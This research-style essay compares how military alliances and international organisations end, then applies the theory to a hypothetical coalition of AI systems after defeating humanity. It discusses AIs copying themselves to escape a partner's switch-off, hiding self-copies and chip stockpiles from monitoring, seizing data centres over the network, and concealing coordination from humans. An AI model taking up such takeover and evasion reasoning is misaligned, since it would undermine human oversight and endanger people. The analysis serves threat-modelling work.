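Soviet ownership explains why the members had little to lose by leaving, but not why they left when they did, because the command had been Soviet since 1955. A third explanation, that the members' governments had changed, fits the timing better, since the command and the weapons were much the same in 1988 as in 1990. Leeds and Savun's finding that alliances are more likely to end early after a large change in a member's internal politics is consistent with this explanation.

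Yet a change of government does not always break an alliance. The dictatorships in Portugal and Greece both fell in 1974, and both countries stayed in NATO, although Greece took its forces out of the integrated command for six years. Neither dictatorship had relied on allied troops to stay in power, whereas the old rulers of Eastern Europe had, and when they fell the Warsaw Pact lost the people who had valued it most. The East German leader Erich Honecker and his Romanian counterpart Nicolae Ceauşescu were horrified to learn that Soviet troops might not come to their aid.

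The reviewers disagree about what brought the Pact down. Compared with Kramer, Michael De Groot gives more weight to debt and to Moscow's shrinking ability to subsidise its allies, and Una Bergmane gives more weight to the Central European governments that chose to leave. Laurien Crump suggests that the alliance was already working badly before 1985. None of these accounts depends on the joint institutions having had much power to hold the members together.

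The Warsaw Pact's institutions may never have been able to hold it together. Before 1989, a member that tried to leave risked invasion, as Hungary had found. Albania did withdraw in 1968, but it shared no land border with any other member. Force was probably much of the reason the Pact lasted, though an observer in 1985 might easily have credited its elaborate command.

The Warsaw Pact's joint military machinery could even help members attack each other, because armies that have practised moving and supplying their forces together can also do so against a fellow member. Exercises under the Pact brought Soviet troops into Czechoslovakia in the early summer of 1968, and in August four other members joined the Soviet invasion.

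### SEATO and the Western European Union

The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) had far fewer institutional assets to lose. The United States, Britain, France, Australia, New Zealand, Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand created it in the mid-1950s to resist communism in the region. It had a headquarters in Bangkok and held exercises, but had no standing forces and no integrated command like NATO's. France stopped taking part in its military work in the 1960s. Pakistan left after losing the 1971 war with India, in which SEATO had not helped it. The remaining members closed the organisation in 1977, two years after the communist victory in Vietnam.

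None of SEATO's members had to rebuild an army or a planning staff when the organisation ended. The United States already had a separate defence treaty with the Philippines, and the treaty behind SEATO remained in force afterwards as a basis for the American commitment to Thailand.

SEATO's most durable assets had little to do with defence. In 1959 it opened a graduate school of engineering in Bangkok, which became the independent Asian Institute of Technology. A cholera laboratory it supported in Dhaka grew into an international centre for research on diarrhoeal disease. Both still operate, because students and patients needed them whether or not the alliance existed.

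Rafferty (2000), in *Alliances as Institutions*, compares SEATO and the Warsaw Pact with NATO and with the alliance between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. In her model, the fate of an institutionalised alliance depends on how well its members think it performs and how strong its norms are. By norms she means shared standards that give members a kind of loyalty to the institution that doesn't depend on its material benefits.

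| | Strong norms | Weak norms |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfactory performance** | The alliance takes on new purposes | The alliance continues unchanged |
| **Unsatisfactory performance** | Members keep it but reduce its scope | Members dissolve it |

Rafferty argues that when conditions change, members of institutionalised alliances first try to save the alliance, then cut it back, and dissolve it only if that fails. Soviet behaviour in 1990 fits this sequence, but the Hungarian and Czechoslovak governments moved quickly to dismantle the Warsaw Pact.

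The model also assumes that members agree about how well their alliance has performed. The Warsaw Pact had performed well for Honecker but badly for the people who replaced his government. Explanations based on norms can also be criticised as circular, as Wallander's classes can, because someone who knows that an alliance dissolved can easily conclude that its norms were weak.

The Western European Union (WEU) ended without any such quarrel. It grew out of a defence treaty that Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed in 1948, and it was mostly dormant during the Cold War because NATO did its work. In the late 1980s its members revived it to build a common European defence policy, and in the 1990s it ran modest missions in the western Balkans. The European Union then decided to run such missions itself and took over the WEU's main functions from 1999. The members dissolved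 the WEU in 2011.

The EU took over little of the WEU. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) reports that the EU kept two agencies, a satellite centre and a research institute, and that only three WEU officials moved into its new defence bodies. One reason so few moved was that EU rules required staff to compete for their posts. The EU did copy some of the WEU's design. Its military staff resembled the WEU's, and it set up a conference of parliamentarians after members of the WEU's assembly complained that they had lost their forum.

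When governments closed the WEU, they gave up the staff and kept the satellite centre, although institutionalists usually argue that experienced staff and established routines are the hardest things to replace. Governments could do without the staff because they still had officers and diplomats who knew the work, and most of those countries still planned together in NATO. The WEU's treaty and organisation both ended, while its members remained at peace and cooperated more closely than before.

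### Twenty-one major organisations that died

Three alliances are too few to show how often heavily institutionalised organisations fail. In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) looked for failures in a list of 534 international organisations created since 1815. They counted an organisation as major if half of all existing states belonged to it at some point, if it had strong powers such as a court or a way to coerce members, or if it employed at least fifty people. Of the 534 organisations, 153 were major by this definition.

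The original data recorded 16 of these as dead, or 10%, compared with 33% of the minor ones. Of those with strong powers, 13% had died, as had 5% of those with at least fifty staff. None of the 11 organisations that met all three conditions had died.

Judging by these figures, large institutions rarely disappear, but governments may create them mainly for tasks they expect to last, such as regulating air travel.

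Dijkstra and Debre checked individual cases and settled on 21 major organisations that had died. The table groups these organisations by the main cause they identified.

| Main cause | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Members wanted a more ambitious order after the Second World War | 6 | League of Nations, International Institute of Agriculture |
| The leading state declined | 3 | Warsaw Pact, Council for Mutual Economic Aid (the Soviet-led economic bloc) |
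| The task was finished or the mandate ran out | 3 | International Refugee Organization |
| A competing organisation took over | 2 | Western European Union |
| Privatisation | 2 | International Telecommunications Satellite Organization |
| Conflict between members, war in the host country, or mismanagement | 3 | Arab Maghreb Union |
| No cause given | 2 | European Atomic Energy Community |

The list is not exact. The Arab Maghreb Union still has a secretariat. One of the organisations without a listed cause, a commission against pollution in the Moselle, still operates in Germany. SEATO is not on the list. Dijkstra and Debre accept that some cases are borderline and put the true number between one and two dozen.

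These causes count against a simple argument from replacement costs. In at least eight of the 21 cases, the six that ended after the war and the two that had competitors, governments still wanted the work done. They abandoned one organisation and relied on another, even though the old one already had members, rules and staff.

The League of Nations is the clearest example. Governments founded it after the First World War to keep the peace, and it barely survived the Second. Its victorious members could have reformed it, but they built the United Nations instead. The League had failed to stop the aggression of the 1930s, and the two strongest victors had no attachment to it. The United States had never joined, and the League had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for invading Finland. Dijkstra and Debre find that the founders of the UN seem hardly to have considered what it would take to negotiate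 a new organisation. Even an institution that is easy to maintain may have little chance of surviving if the states that have become most powerful dislike it.

The League's officials could do little to save it. War had surrounded Geneva, Switzerland's neutrality deprived them of local support, and many of their colleagues had moved to London, Montreal, Washington or Princeton. Some officials drafted a report in 1944 to improve the League's reputation. League officials had no assigned seats when they arrived at the 1945 San Francisco conference, where governments negotiated the UN's charter.

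The International Refugee Organization (IRO) ended because its main task in Europe was largely complete. Governments set it up in 1946 to care for and resettle about 1.5 million displaced people. By 1949 it employed nearly 2,900 international staff. Organizations with large secretariats usually last a long time, but the IRO's members closed it in 1952. The United States paid more than half the budget and wanted it closed, and there is little sign that the staff tried to win a wider mandate.

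The IRO might have moved on to refugees elsewhere, who still needed help. Its skill in running camps could be used anywhere, but many of its assets were camps in Western Europe, and a camp in Germany is of no use to refugees in Asia. Dijkstra and Debre conclude that the members treated these assets as sunk.

### What passed to the successors

What an organisation built can outlast it. Dijkstra and colleagues studied 26 major organisations that had ended and looked for what they call an afterlife. The group overlaps with the 21 deaths but also includes organisations that others had formally replaced or absorbed. Each case received up to three points for legal and institutional continuity, meaning that another body took over its functions, copied its structure or referred to it in legal documents. It could receive up to three more for assets: the transfer of property, the transfer of a substantial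 share of the staff, and the full and automatic transfer of everything it owned.

In 21 of the 26 cases, another institution took over functions, assets or both. Nine of these were full replacements and 12 were partial. The remaining five had no successor.

Some of the surviving assets had a lasting influence. The UN inherited the League's headquarters in Geneva, and 200 League officials went to work for it. The International Institute of Agriculture had been in Rome, and after the war Italy offered an attractive building there to the institute's successor, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. It moved from Washington to Rome in 1951, although two thirds of its staff refused to go.

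Assets can therefore outlive the partnership that built them, but the two military organisations in the study support this only weakly. The WEU scored two points out of three for legal and institutional continuity and one for assets. The Warsaw Pact scored zero on both. Its headquarters officers went home, and no organisation took its place. It was one of five organisations in the study that had no afterlife, as was the Soviet-led economic bloc. In several of the five cases, demand for cooperation had declined along with the power of a dominant state.

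Most of the 21 transfers were also peaceful, and many were between bodies with similar members. Governments that trust each other can divide a library and settle the pensions. They also had a reason to pass assets on, since they still wanted someone to advise farmers or shelter refugees. We can't learn from the study what happens to a valuable asset when its former owners are about to fight over it.

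Even the successful transfers qualify the institutionalist argument. If another body can take over an asset and use it with other partners, the asset's value is a reason to keep it but not necessarily to keep the alliance. The League's building, for example, was worth as much to the UN as it had been to the League, so it was not partner-specific.

### What the statistical tests find

In a 1997 study of 207 alliances between 1816 and 1984, the political scientist Scott Bennett used an alliance's age as a sign of institutionalisation, reasoning that procedures and habits build up over time. If so, older alliances should be less likely to end in a given year, but he did not find this pattern. Age is a crude measure, though, because two states can leave a treaty untouched for thirty years without creating any joint offices, and their reasons for signing it may fade in the meantime.

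Leeds and Savun proposed that alliances with integrated commands, joint bases and coordinated planning would be less likely to end in violation, because these arrangements would be expensive to replace.

Their method gives each alliance, at any time, separate risks of being violated, being renegotiated, expiring on schedule, and losing a member to conquest. This matters because institutions might reduce one risk while raising another. For example, a joint command could discourage a member from walking out but give it a better chance of negotiating new terms. A test that treated both outcomes as the same kind of ending might find no effect.

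In their introduction, Leeds and Savun mostly emphasise factors other than institutionalisation. Alliances were more likely to end early when threats, power or internal politics changed, or when a member allied with a new partner. Democracies seemed less likely to break their agreements. The treaty feature they single out is a fixed term, which made renegotiation more likely.

The study's sample also leaves out every alliance with more than two members, including NATO, the Warsaw Pact, SEATO and the WEU. It therefore provides little evidence about the large organisations at the centre of the debate.

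Chen studied 125 two-member treaties between 1945 and 2001 and separated fixed assets from formal organisation. Fixed assets include military bases, joint forces and specialised defence work that one ally does for both. A yearly meeting of defence ministers is formal organisation, but it costs little and a member loses little by giving it up. Chen expected bases and similar investments to help allies settle disputes, because each ally can see what the other would lose by leaving and so has more reason to believe that a complaint is a request for better terms rather than a first step towards leaving.

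Treaties with military installations had a 9.9% yearly probability of being revised, compared with 2.3% for treaties without them. If those rates stayed constant, about 65% of treaties with installations would be revised within ten years, compared with about 21% of those without.

This is a large difference, but it does not show that installations keep alliances together. Installations were not significantly associated with revision rather than abrogation, the outright ending of the treaty, and in one of Chen's models they were associated with more abrogation. Perhaps installations make allies more likely to change a treaty in one direction or the other. A foreign base gives the host government something to lose, but it can also cause disputes between the two governments, as de Gaulle's expulsion of the allied bases showed. Formal organisation had no significant effect.

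Allies can also adapt without many institutional assets or sunk costs. Britain and Japan had no joint headquarters, but they renewed their 1902 alliance in 1905 and 1911. In 1905 Japan was about to defeat Russia, the rival that had worried them both. Chen notes that this removed Britain's fear of a Russian advance in Manchuria but increased its concern about what Japan might do in China. Realists think roughly this situation, with a weakened enemy and a partner growing stronger, is the most dangerous for an alliance. Britain and Japan settled their differences by changing the treaty. Their alliance lasted until the early 1920s, and they went to war with each other in 1941.

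### Alliances that states already expected to last

All these tests share a selection problem that better measures of institutions would not solve. Governments decide how much to build, and they are more likely to pay for a joint headquarters if they expect the alliance to last. Institutionalised alliances might therefore last longer even if the institutions had no effect.

An invented example shows how misleading it can be. Suppose there are 100 alliances. Fifty rest on lasting common interests, and each has a 2% chance of ending in the next year. The other fifty rest on passing interests, and each has a 10% chance. Governments can roughly tell which is which, so they build headquarters in 40 of the first group and only 10 of the second, but the headquarters have no effect.

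The 50 alliances with headquarters then have an average risk of (40 × 2% + 10 × 10%) / 50 = 3.6%. For the 50 without, it is (10 × 2% + 40 × 10%) / 50 = 8.4%. A researcher who could not observe the members' interests would conclude that headquarters cut the risk by more than half, even though they have no effect on it.

There is some evidence that governments plan this way. Leeds and Savun argue that leaders who are unsure how long an alliance will be useful may give it a fixed term. The alliances in their sample that ended on schedule or because their purpose was complete had the shortest average life, but their members had never meant them to last. If governments set the length of a treaty by how long they expect to need it, they probably decide how much to spend on headquarters the same way.

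Rafferty's theory implies another form of selection, because she argues that states institutionalise an alliance when they face several kinds of threat at once. Such an alliance could survive the loss of one threat simply because the others remained. NATO's members worried about Germany and instability in Europe as well as the Soviet Union, so they might have had reason to stay together after 1991 even with a much smaller organisation.

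Selection can also hide a real effect of institutions on how long alliances last. Allies that distrust each other may build joint commands and inspections because they fear a breakup, as NATO's members did when they rearmed West Germany. These alliances would be fragile without their institutions. If the institutions made them only as durable as the average alliance, a simple comparison of durations would show no benefit, even though the institutions had made the alliances last longer, as their founders intended.

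Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing alliances with similar members and similar threats, but they can't observe what governments privately expected. A shock that nobody had planned for would be a better test. The events of 1989 come fairly close, because few people in either bloc had foreseen them and both blocs had built their commands decades earlier. NATO survived and the Warsaw Pact dissolved, but NATO's members had mostly joined by choice and could leave without being invaded, while several of the Pact's members had stayed under threat of force. With only two alliances that differed so much, this test can't show how much their institutions contributed to the outcome.

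## What AI systems allied against humans would hold in common

Whether shared assets could hold an AI coalition together depends on what its members would share. They would most likely share the data centres and power supplies they run on, the factories that make their chips, the code and message formats they use to work together, and any arrangements for monitoring each other.

The alliance literature suggests four questions about each of these. Would it still be useful after humans were defeated? Would it be worth less to a member without the partners? Could one member take it by force and use it alone? How long would a member acting alone need to replace what the partnership provided (its rebuild time)? There is current evidence about rebuild times, but the other answers in the table extend the theory to machines by reasoning alone.

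| Asset | Useful after victory? | Worth less without the partners? | Seizable? | Rebuild time at present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | Yes, for almost any goal | Only if partners supply something they need | Yes, if captured intact | Months for a data centre if chips and power are available, often years for new power stations |
| Chip factories and their suppliers | Yes, because chips wear out | Much less if members hold different stages of production | Yes, but easily damaged | Three to five years for a known process, five to seven for a new one |
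| Code | Mostly | Hardly | No need, since a copy is enough | None for a member with a copy, otherwise days to months |
| Communication protocols | Yes, if members still deal with each other | Almost worthless | Nothing to gain | Probably hours or days |
| Mutual monitoring | Yes, perhaps more than before | Worthless | The equipment, but not the reassurance | Weeks for the equipment, but gaps in the records may be permanent |

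### Data centres and power

The same chips can run AI systems with different goals, so a data centre would be as useful after victory as before it. In the earlier two-by-two table, it belongs with the airfield, among assets that suit new tasks and keep most of their value without the partners. A member that left with half of the coalition's data centres could keep using them much as before.

An AI system would depend on its partners more if they controlled something its data centres needed. One system might run the power stations while another ran the data centres, or two systems might pool their chips for jobs too large for either. A system might also run partly on a partner's machines. It would then have a strong reason not to quarrel with that partner, but the partner could switch it off, so a cautious system would copy itself elsewhere as soon as it had room on other machines.

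Data centres are also tempting to seize, because an attacker could use their computing power for its own goals almost at once. It might not even need robots or weapons, since it could take control of the machines over the network by breaking into the software that manages them. But the defender might destroy the chips, or might have arranged beforehand that they would run only with more than one party's consent, so an attacker could expect to capture only some of the computing power.

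Builders can build a data centre quickly when they already have chips and power. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI said it had built one in Memphis, with 100,000 AI chips, in 122 days. But xAI started with an existing factory building, bought its chips from Nvidia and brought in gas turbines to add to the local power supply. An AI system that had just left a coalition might have none of these.

Electricity can take much longer to replace, since a nuclear power station often takes about a decade to build. Thubron, in *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"*, lists power among the shortages affecting the chip industry. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that investors worry about continued bottlenecks in data-centre construction. A departing member might recover within a year if it already controlled spare power stations and a stock of chips, but could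 otherwise wait much longer.

### Chip factories and their suppliers

Chips wear out, and newer ones do more work with the same electricity. A coalition that expected to last would therefore need chip factories, which take years to build.

C.C. Wei heads TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A new generation of chips takes longer. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing the technology, building the capacity and increasing production takes five to seven years.

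Higher spending has not removed the delay. By July, TSMC had raised its planned 2026 investment to between $60 billion and $64 billion and was building 13 fabs in Taiwan alone, some of them for packaging chips. Thubron quotes Wei as saying that the company would still need a long time to meet demand.

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, fast memory chips placed beside them. The South Korean company SK Hynix makes more than half of the world's supply. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* reports an estimate from Chey Tae-won, whose group controls SK Hynix, that securing more wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, takes at least four to five years. SK Hynix announced a memory-packaging plant in Indiana in 2024. According to The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026), it expects volume production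 there in the third quarter of 2029, about five years after the announcement.

Chipmakers have reasons to make their business sound slow and difficult. When Wei said in April that there were "no shortcuts", he was answering a question about Musk's plan to make his own chips. HotHardware's *SK Hynix Vows To Double Wafer Capacity To Combat AI Memory Shortage* also says that a fab on undeveloped land often takes more than five years, but suggests that Chey's forecast of a long shortage may push customers into buying at inflated prices. The Indiana schedule is better evidence than these general remarks, because a company has little to gain from opening its own plant late.

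The wafer shortage is a poorer guide than construction times to what would happen after an AI victory. Chey said that supply was more than 20% below demand, and Ganglani reports that customers have already reserved over half of SK Hynix's production for 2027 and 2028. Most of this demand would disappear with the human economy, because it comes from people who want phones and computers and from companies that hope to sell them AI services. Demand may fall sooner. By October SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since the middle of the year, partly because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. Construction times should change less than demand, because a fab takes years to build however many customers are waiting.

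How strongly chipmaking tied the members together would depend on how they divided it. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If one system controlled ASML and its suppliers while another controlled TSMC's fabs, neither could expand production for long without the other. If one system controlled every stage, it could make chips without its partners, but they would depend on it for new chips and would have a reason to take its factories.

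Those chip factories would be harder to capture in working order than a data centre. Dust or a brief power cut can ruin chips in production, and a defender could disable the machines before losing them. A human conqueror would also need the engineers' experience, as with Frieden's multinational factories. An AI system might manage better if it already had that knowledge or could copy it from the factory's records.

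A member without a fab would lose computing power gradually after a split. Suppose two members separate, each with the same number of chips. One has no fab and loses 10% of its chips each year. The other has a fab that replaces its failed chips and adds another 20% a year. After four years, the middle of Wei's range for building a fab, the first member has 0.9⁴ = 0.66 of its original chips. The second has 1.2⁴ = 2.07 times its original number, or about three times as many as the first. The member without a fab could keep running throughout, but it would fall further behind a possible enemy each year.

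### Building without a human economy

All these rebuild times come from a human economy, and AI systems in control of the world's industry might build faster. Thubron reports that environmental permits and labour shortages have slowed TSMC's American plans. The systems would not need permits, and with enough robots they could build day and night. They would also have no shareholders worried about overbuilding. They might save time by converting older factories, as TSMC is doing by adapting some equipment from its 5-nanometre lines to make more advanced 3-nanometre chips.

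Other stages would be harder to shorten. An advanced chip spends roughly three months in a fab, and engineers improve production by making a batch, testing it and trying again. If the stages of a project now take times t₁, t₂ and so on, and AI systems could do them s₁, s₂ and so on times faster, the whole project would take

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + …

Suppose a fab now takes 48 months: 12 waiting for permits and workers, 24 building and installing machines, and 12 increasing output. AI systems might eliminate the waiting, build and install twice as fast, and increase output one and a half times as fast. The project would then take 12 + 8 = 20 months, less than half the present time, but a departing member would still be without new chips during those months.

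Rebuilding could also take longer than it does now. A war against humans might destroy ports, power lines and specialised factories, and the AI systems might still need human technicians for repairs that robots could not do. A member acting alone would have only its own share of the surviving suppliers. Rebuilding times could therefore be shorter or longer than the present figures.

### Code

Software is already much quicker to replace. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 agents at a time. The work would have cost about $165,000 at the AI provider's normal prices. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

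The agents mostly worked in small groups. One wrote the new code, at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another made the corrections. At one point, about 16,000 errors stopped the translation from compiling into a program that a computer could run. The agents divided up the errors and fixed them, then kept working until the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on every operating system it supported.

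Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model he used, so he had an interest in reporting a success. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer outside Anthropic, examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the new version of Bun inside it, along with the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that Anthropic is using the translation, but not how long it took or what it cost.

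Translating Bun was also easier than writing it from scratch would have been, because the agents had the old code to follow and tests with about a million individual checks that worked whatever language the program was written in. The translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. A member that left a coalition without the code, or without good tests for its replacement, might need much longer. It would also have to be more careful with software that controlled a power station, where one missed fault could do serious damage.

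Few members of an AI coalition would lose much by leaving, because each could take a copy of all the shared code. The partners would still have their own copies, so nobody would need to divide the code or seize it. Even code that had taken years to write and would be very expensive to replace would give nobody a reason to stay. A departing member would lose only what it could not copy, such as a program that ran solely on a partner's machines, or the partner's passwords and encryption keys.

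Even a member that had to replace its code would lose little by human standards if it could work as fast as Sumner's agents. Suppose it loses 10 units of value for each year it is without an asset. It would lose about 0.3 units in 11 days without its code and 40 in four years without a fab, not counting the expense of rebuilding either.

An alliance has lock-in when a member would lose more than it gained by leaving, even though it would not join today on the same terms. Programmers use the word similarly, for tools that have become too difficult to abandon. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that programming languages used to be lock-in and increasingly are not. Hashimoto thought the Bun team could now move to almost any language in a week or two. AI systems that share code would probably have much less to undo when leaving an alliance than armies that share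 standards.

### Communication protocols

A communication protocol is a set of rules for the form and meaning of messages. It is almost entirely partner-specific, because a member with nobody to talk to has no use for it. But it is not a strong tie. The loss that would matter to a departing member is the partner's cooperation, not the format, and two systems still willing to cooperate could probably agree on a new format within hours.

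Shared expectations, such as NATO members' reluctance to break silence by objecting to a proposed decision, might be harder to replace. AI systems that had worked together might have learned which promises a partner keeps and how it responds to complaints. Each could store a complete record of these dealings, but the record would be much less useful with a new partner. The record could also help a member predict how its former partner would fight.

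Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the AI evaluation organisation METR published in August. The finding shows that agents from one developer can come to share infrastructure, but it is not evidence of a coalition between systems with different goals, or of lock-in.

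### Arrangements for monitoring each other

Two AI systems might place sensors in each other's data centres, keep joint records of what each was computing, or inspect each other's new copies before they ran. These would be mistrust-specific assets, like NATO's multinational command. The systems might need them more after defeating humans, because each would then have more to fear from the other. A member that seized the equipment would gain some sensors but lose the reassurance they had provided.

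It would also keep whatever it had learned. Inspectors find out where a partner's machines are, how it protects them and which ones it most needs. This would help in an attack, much as exercises in Czechoslovakia may have helped the Warsaw Pact armies that invaded it in 1968. The systems would want to detect preparations for an attack without revealing their own weak points, which could be difficult because knowing where a data centre is helps both in monitoring it and in attacking it.

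New sensors might take only weeks to install, but they could not record what happened before then. In June 2022 Iran removed surveillance cameras with which the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored its nuclear sites. The agency later reported that it could no longer account for how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had made. An AI system that suspended inspections for a year could likewise build up a hidden store of chips. It could also hide copies of itself, which would be much easier to conceal than centrifuges.

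The coalition might not have built much monitoring by the time it won. While humans were still in control, every extra message or sensor would have increased the risk of discovery. The systems would have had some reason to accept that risk, since a partner might betray them to humans in return for better treatment. But they might have used only a few simple checks and put off anything more elaborate until after victory, when they would have to negotiate it without a common enemy.

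### Who would defend the coalition's institutions?

An AI coalition would probably use subordinate agents to run its data centres, plan factory production and carry out inspections. These agents would lack most of the reasons NATO's employees have for resisting closure. They would have no salaries or pensions to lose, and a member that wanted to close a joint body could retrain its agents for other work or switch them off.

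Subordinate agents might still resist if they had goals of their own. The coalition's members would be systems whose developers had tried and failed to give them the intended goals. Having overthrown humans, they would know how dangerous disobedient subordinates could be, but they might be no better than their developers at giving the agents they trained the intended goals. For instance, an agent trained to keep a power station running might come to resist anything that could stop it from doing so, including its own replacement.

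It would also matter who could retrain a joint staff. If retraining required every member's approval, one member could not easily get rid of agents it found inconvenient. Agents that were copies of a single member would probably just serve that member. The coalition might keep some human technicians if robots could not do all the maintenance. The technicians might prefer the coalition to a war that could kill them, or hope that a quarrel among the systems would give humans a chance to regain control.

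Agents with their own goals could be much more powerful than NATO's civil servants. Governments can overrule an alliance's staff, but agents that physically ran a power supply could cut it off. Yet agents that want to keep a power station running don't necessarily want peace between its owners. They might oppose a war that threatened to damage the station, or help whichever member could capture it with the least damage.

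## Whether shared assets would prevent a breakup after victory

The argument that shared assets would keep an AI coalition at peace has four premises:

- The members build assets together while humans are still a threat.
- Those assets stay useful once humans are defeated.
- They are worth less to a member without its partners.
- Losing them would cost an attacker more than it could expect to gain by winning.

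Even if the first three are all true, the members may still fight, because an attacker might accept losing something valuable to gain everything its partner owns.

### The premises about the assets

The members might build very little together. A secret campaign leaves few chances to set up joint facilities, and systems that expected to become rivals would have reason to avoid depending on each other, just as a buyer who expects a hold-up chooses less specialised equipment. They would probably share more if the struggle lasted for years and they had to run power stations and factories during it.

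Most of what the coalition built would stay useful after victory, except tools for deceiving or fighting humans. But little of it would both lose much of its value if the partners left and be slow to replace. Chip production divided between members comes closest, and it would hold them together only until one member learned to do the other's part.

### A model of the last premise

A hypothetical model shows what the last premise requires. Two AI systems, A and B, have defeated humanity and divided its resources equally. Each gets 50 units of value a year from its own share and 10 more from operating jointly with the other, so peace is worth 60 units a year to each.

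If A attacks, it has a 55% chance of winning everything and a 45% chance of being destroyed and getting nothing. The winner immediately starts drawing 100 a year from the combined resources. It gets the joint benefit of 20 only after the rebuild time T, when it has learned to do what its partner did.

Let r be the yearly discount rate, so that a benefit of 1 a year forever is worth e^(−rT)/r today if it begins T years late. To A, then:

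peace is worth 60 / r

attack is worth 0.55 × (100 + 20e^(−rT)) / r

A does better by attacking when 100 + 20e^(−rT) is greater than 60/0.55, or about 109.1, which happens when rT is less than about 0.79. The table shows what an attack is worth to A as a steady yearly income, to compare with the 60 it gets from peace.

| Discount rate | T = 1 year | T = 5 years | T = 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65.9 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
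| 5% | 65.5 | 63.6 | 59.0 |
| 20% | 64.0 | 59.0 | 55.2 |

If rebuilding takes five years, roughly what a chip factory takes today, attacking is worthwhile at a discount rate of 1% but not at 20%. A patient system gives little weight to five years without the joint benefit if it expects to keep its gains for centuries. An AI system might well be more patient than a government, since it need not age or face elections. Its discount rate would be higher if it thought something else might soon destroy it whether or not it attacked.

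In this model, lock-in can prevent an attack only when A's advantage is fairly small, with a chance of winning between 50% and 60%. A would attack at any chance above 50% if the winner could replace the joint benefit at once, but would need a chance above 60% if the winner could never replace it. Lock-in would deter stronger attackers if the members depended on each other more heavily. If joint operation supplied half of each member's income and the winner could never replace that half, A would gain nothing even from certain victory.

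Permanent destruction is a stronger deterrent than delay. If war destroyed a tenth of everything for good, an attack would be worth at most 0.9 × 0.55 × 120 = 59.4 a year, less than peace, no matter how patient A was. If the winner instead got nothing for five years and then 120 a year forever, an attack would still be worth about 62.8 a year at a discount rate of 1%, so a patient attacker would put up with ruined factories if it could rebuild them in five years.

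If A holds back from attacking B, it does so mainly because it might lose the war, not because B is valuable as a partner. If A could take everything from B without a fight, it would lose at most the 10 a year it gets from joint operation and gain B's 50. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, by Mohseni (2026), makes a similar point about humans and AI. In Mohseni's model, humans have leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them only if it depends on what they supply or if they can do it enough harm.

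### Why they might bargain instead

So far, the model lets A only attack or leave things as they are, but A could also demand a payment. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that this possibility makes war hard to explain, because fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided between them.

In Fearon's example, two players are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

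The same reasoning applies to A and B. At a discount rate of 1% and a rebuild time of five years, war is worth 65.5 a year to A and 53.6 to B. B would therefore gain by paying A up to 6.4 a year not to attack, and A would gain by accepting anything above 5.5. If B pays 6, A has 66 and B has 54, and both are better off than in a war.

The agreement is peaceful but hardly fair, since B loses a tenth of its income only because A could threaten it. Mohseni observes that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed.

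Lock-in makes such agreements easier to find. If rebuilding took twenty years, any payment between about 4.0 and 7.6 would be better for both than war, a range almost four times as wide. If war also destroyed a tenth of everything, B would not have to pay at all.

Fearon finds two main explanations for why rational parties would fight even though a deal exists in every one of these cases. The parties may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

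Japan and Russia in 1904 illustrate the problem of private information. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew from its spies how weak Russia was in the region, but it could not prove its own strength without revealing how it planned to fight, so Russia refused to compromise.

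If A and B each believed they had a 55% chance of winning, each would demand at least 65.5 a year to stay at peace. Those demands add up to 131, but they have only 120 to divide. Having fought humans together, they might know each other's abilities well enough to avoid this mistake. But each would also have had reason to hide some of its strength for a later quarrel.

### Promises that shifting power makes worthless

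Better information would not solve the other problem. In Fearon's account of preventive war, both sides know that one of them is growing stronger. The rising side would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, since it doesn't want to be attacked while it is still weak, but once it is stronger it will have an incentive to demand better terms. The declining side may therefore fight now because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

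Fearon cites Germany's fear of Russia's growing military power before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not push Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had little reason to keep such a promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a general war, though it was not enough to cause one by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let V be the present value of everything the two sides could divide. Let M_A and M_B be what A and B could each secure by fighting, and let δ be the value today of 1 unit in the next period. If A is the rising side, bargaining breaks down when

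δM_A(next period) − M_A(now) > V − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)].

The left side measures how much A's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, what A and B save by not fighting. War follows when the shift in power is greater than the surplus, because A cannot credibly offer B enough to make waiting worthwhile.

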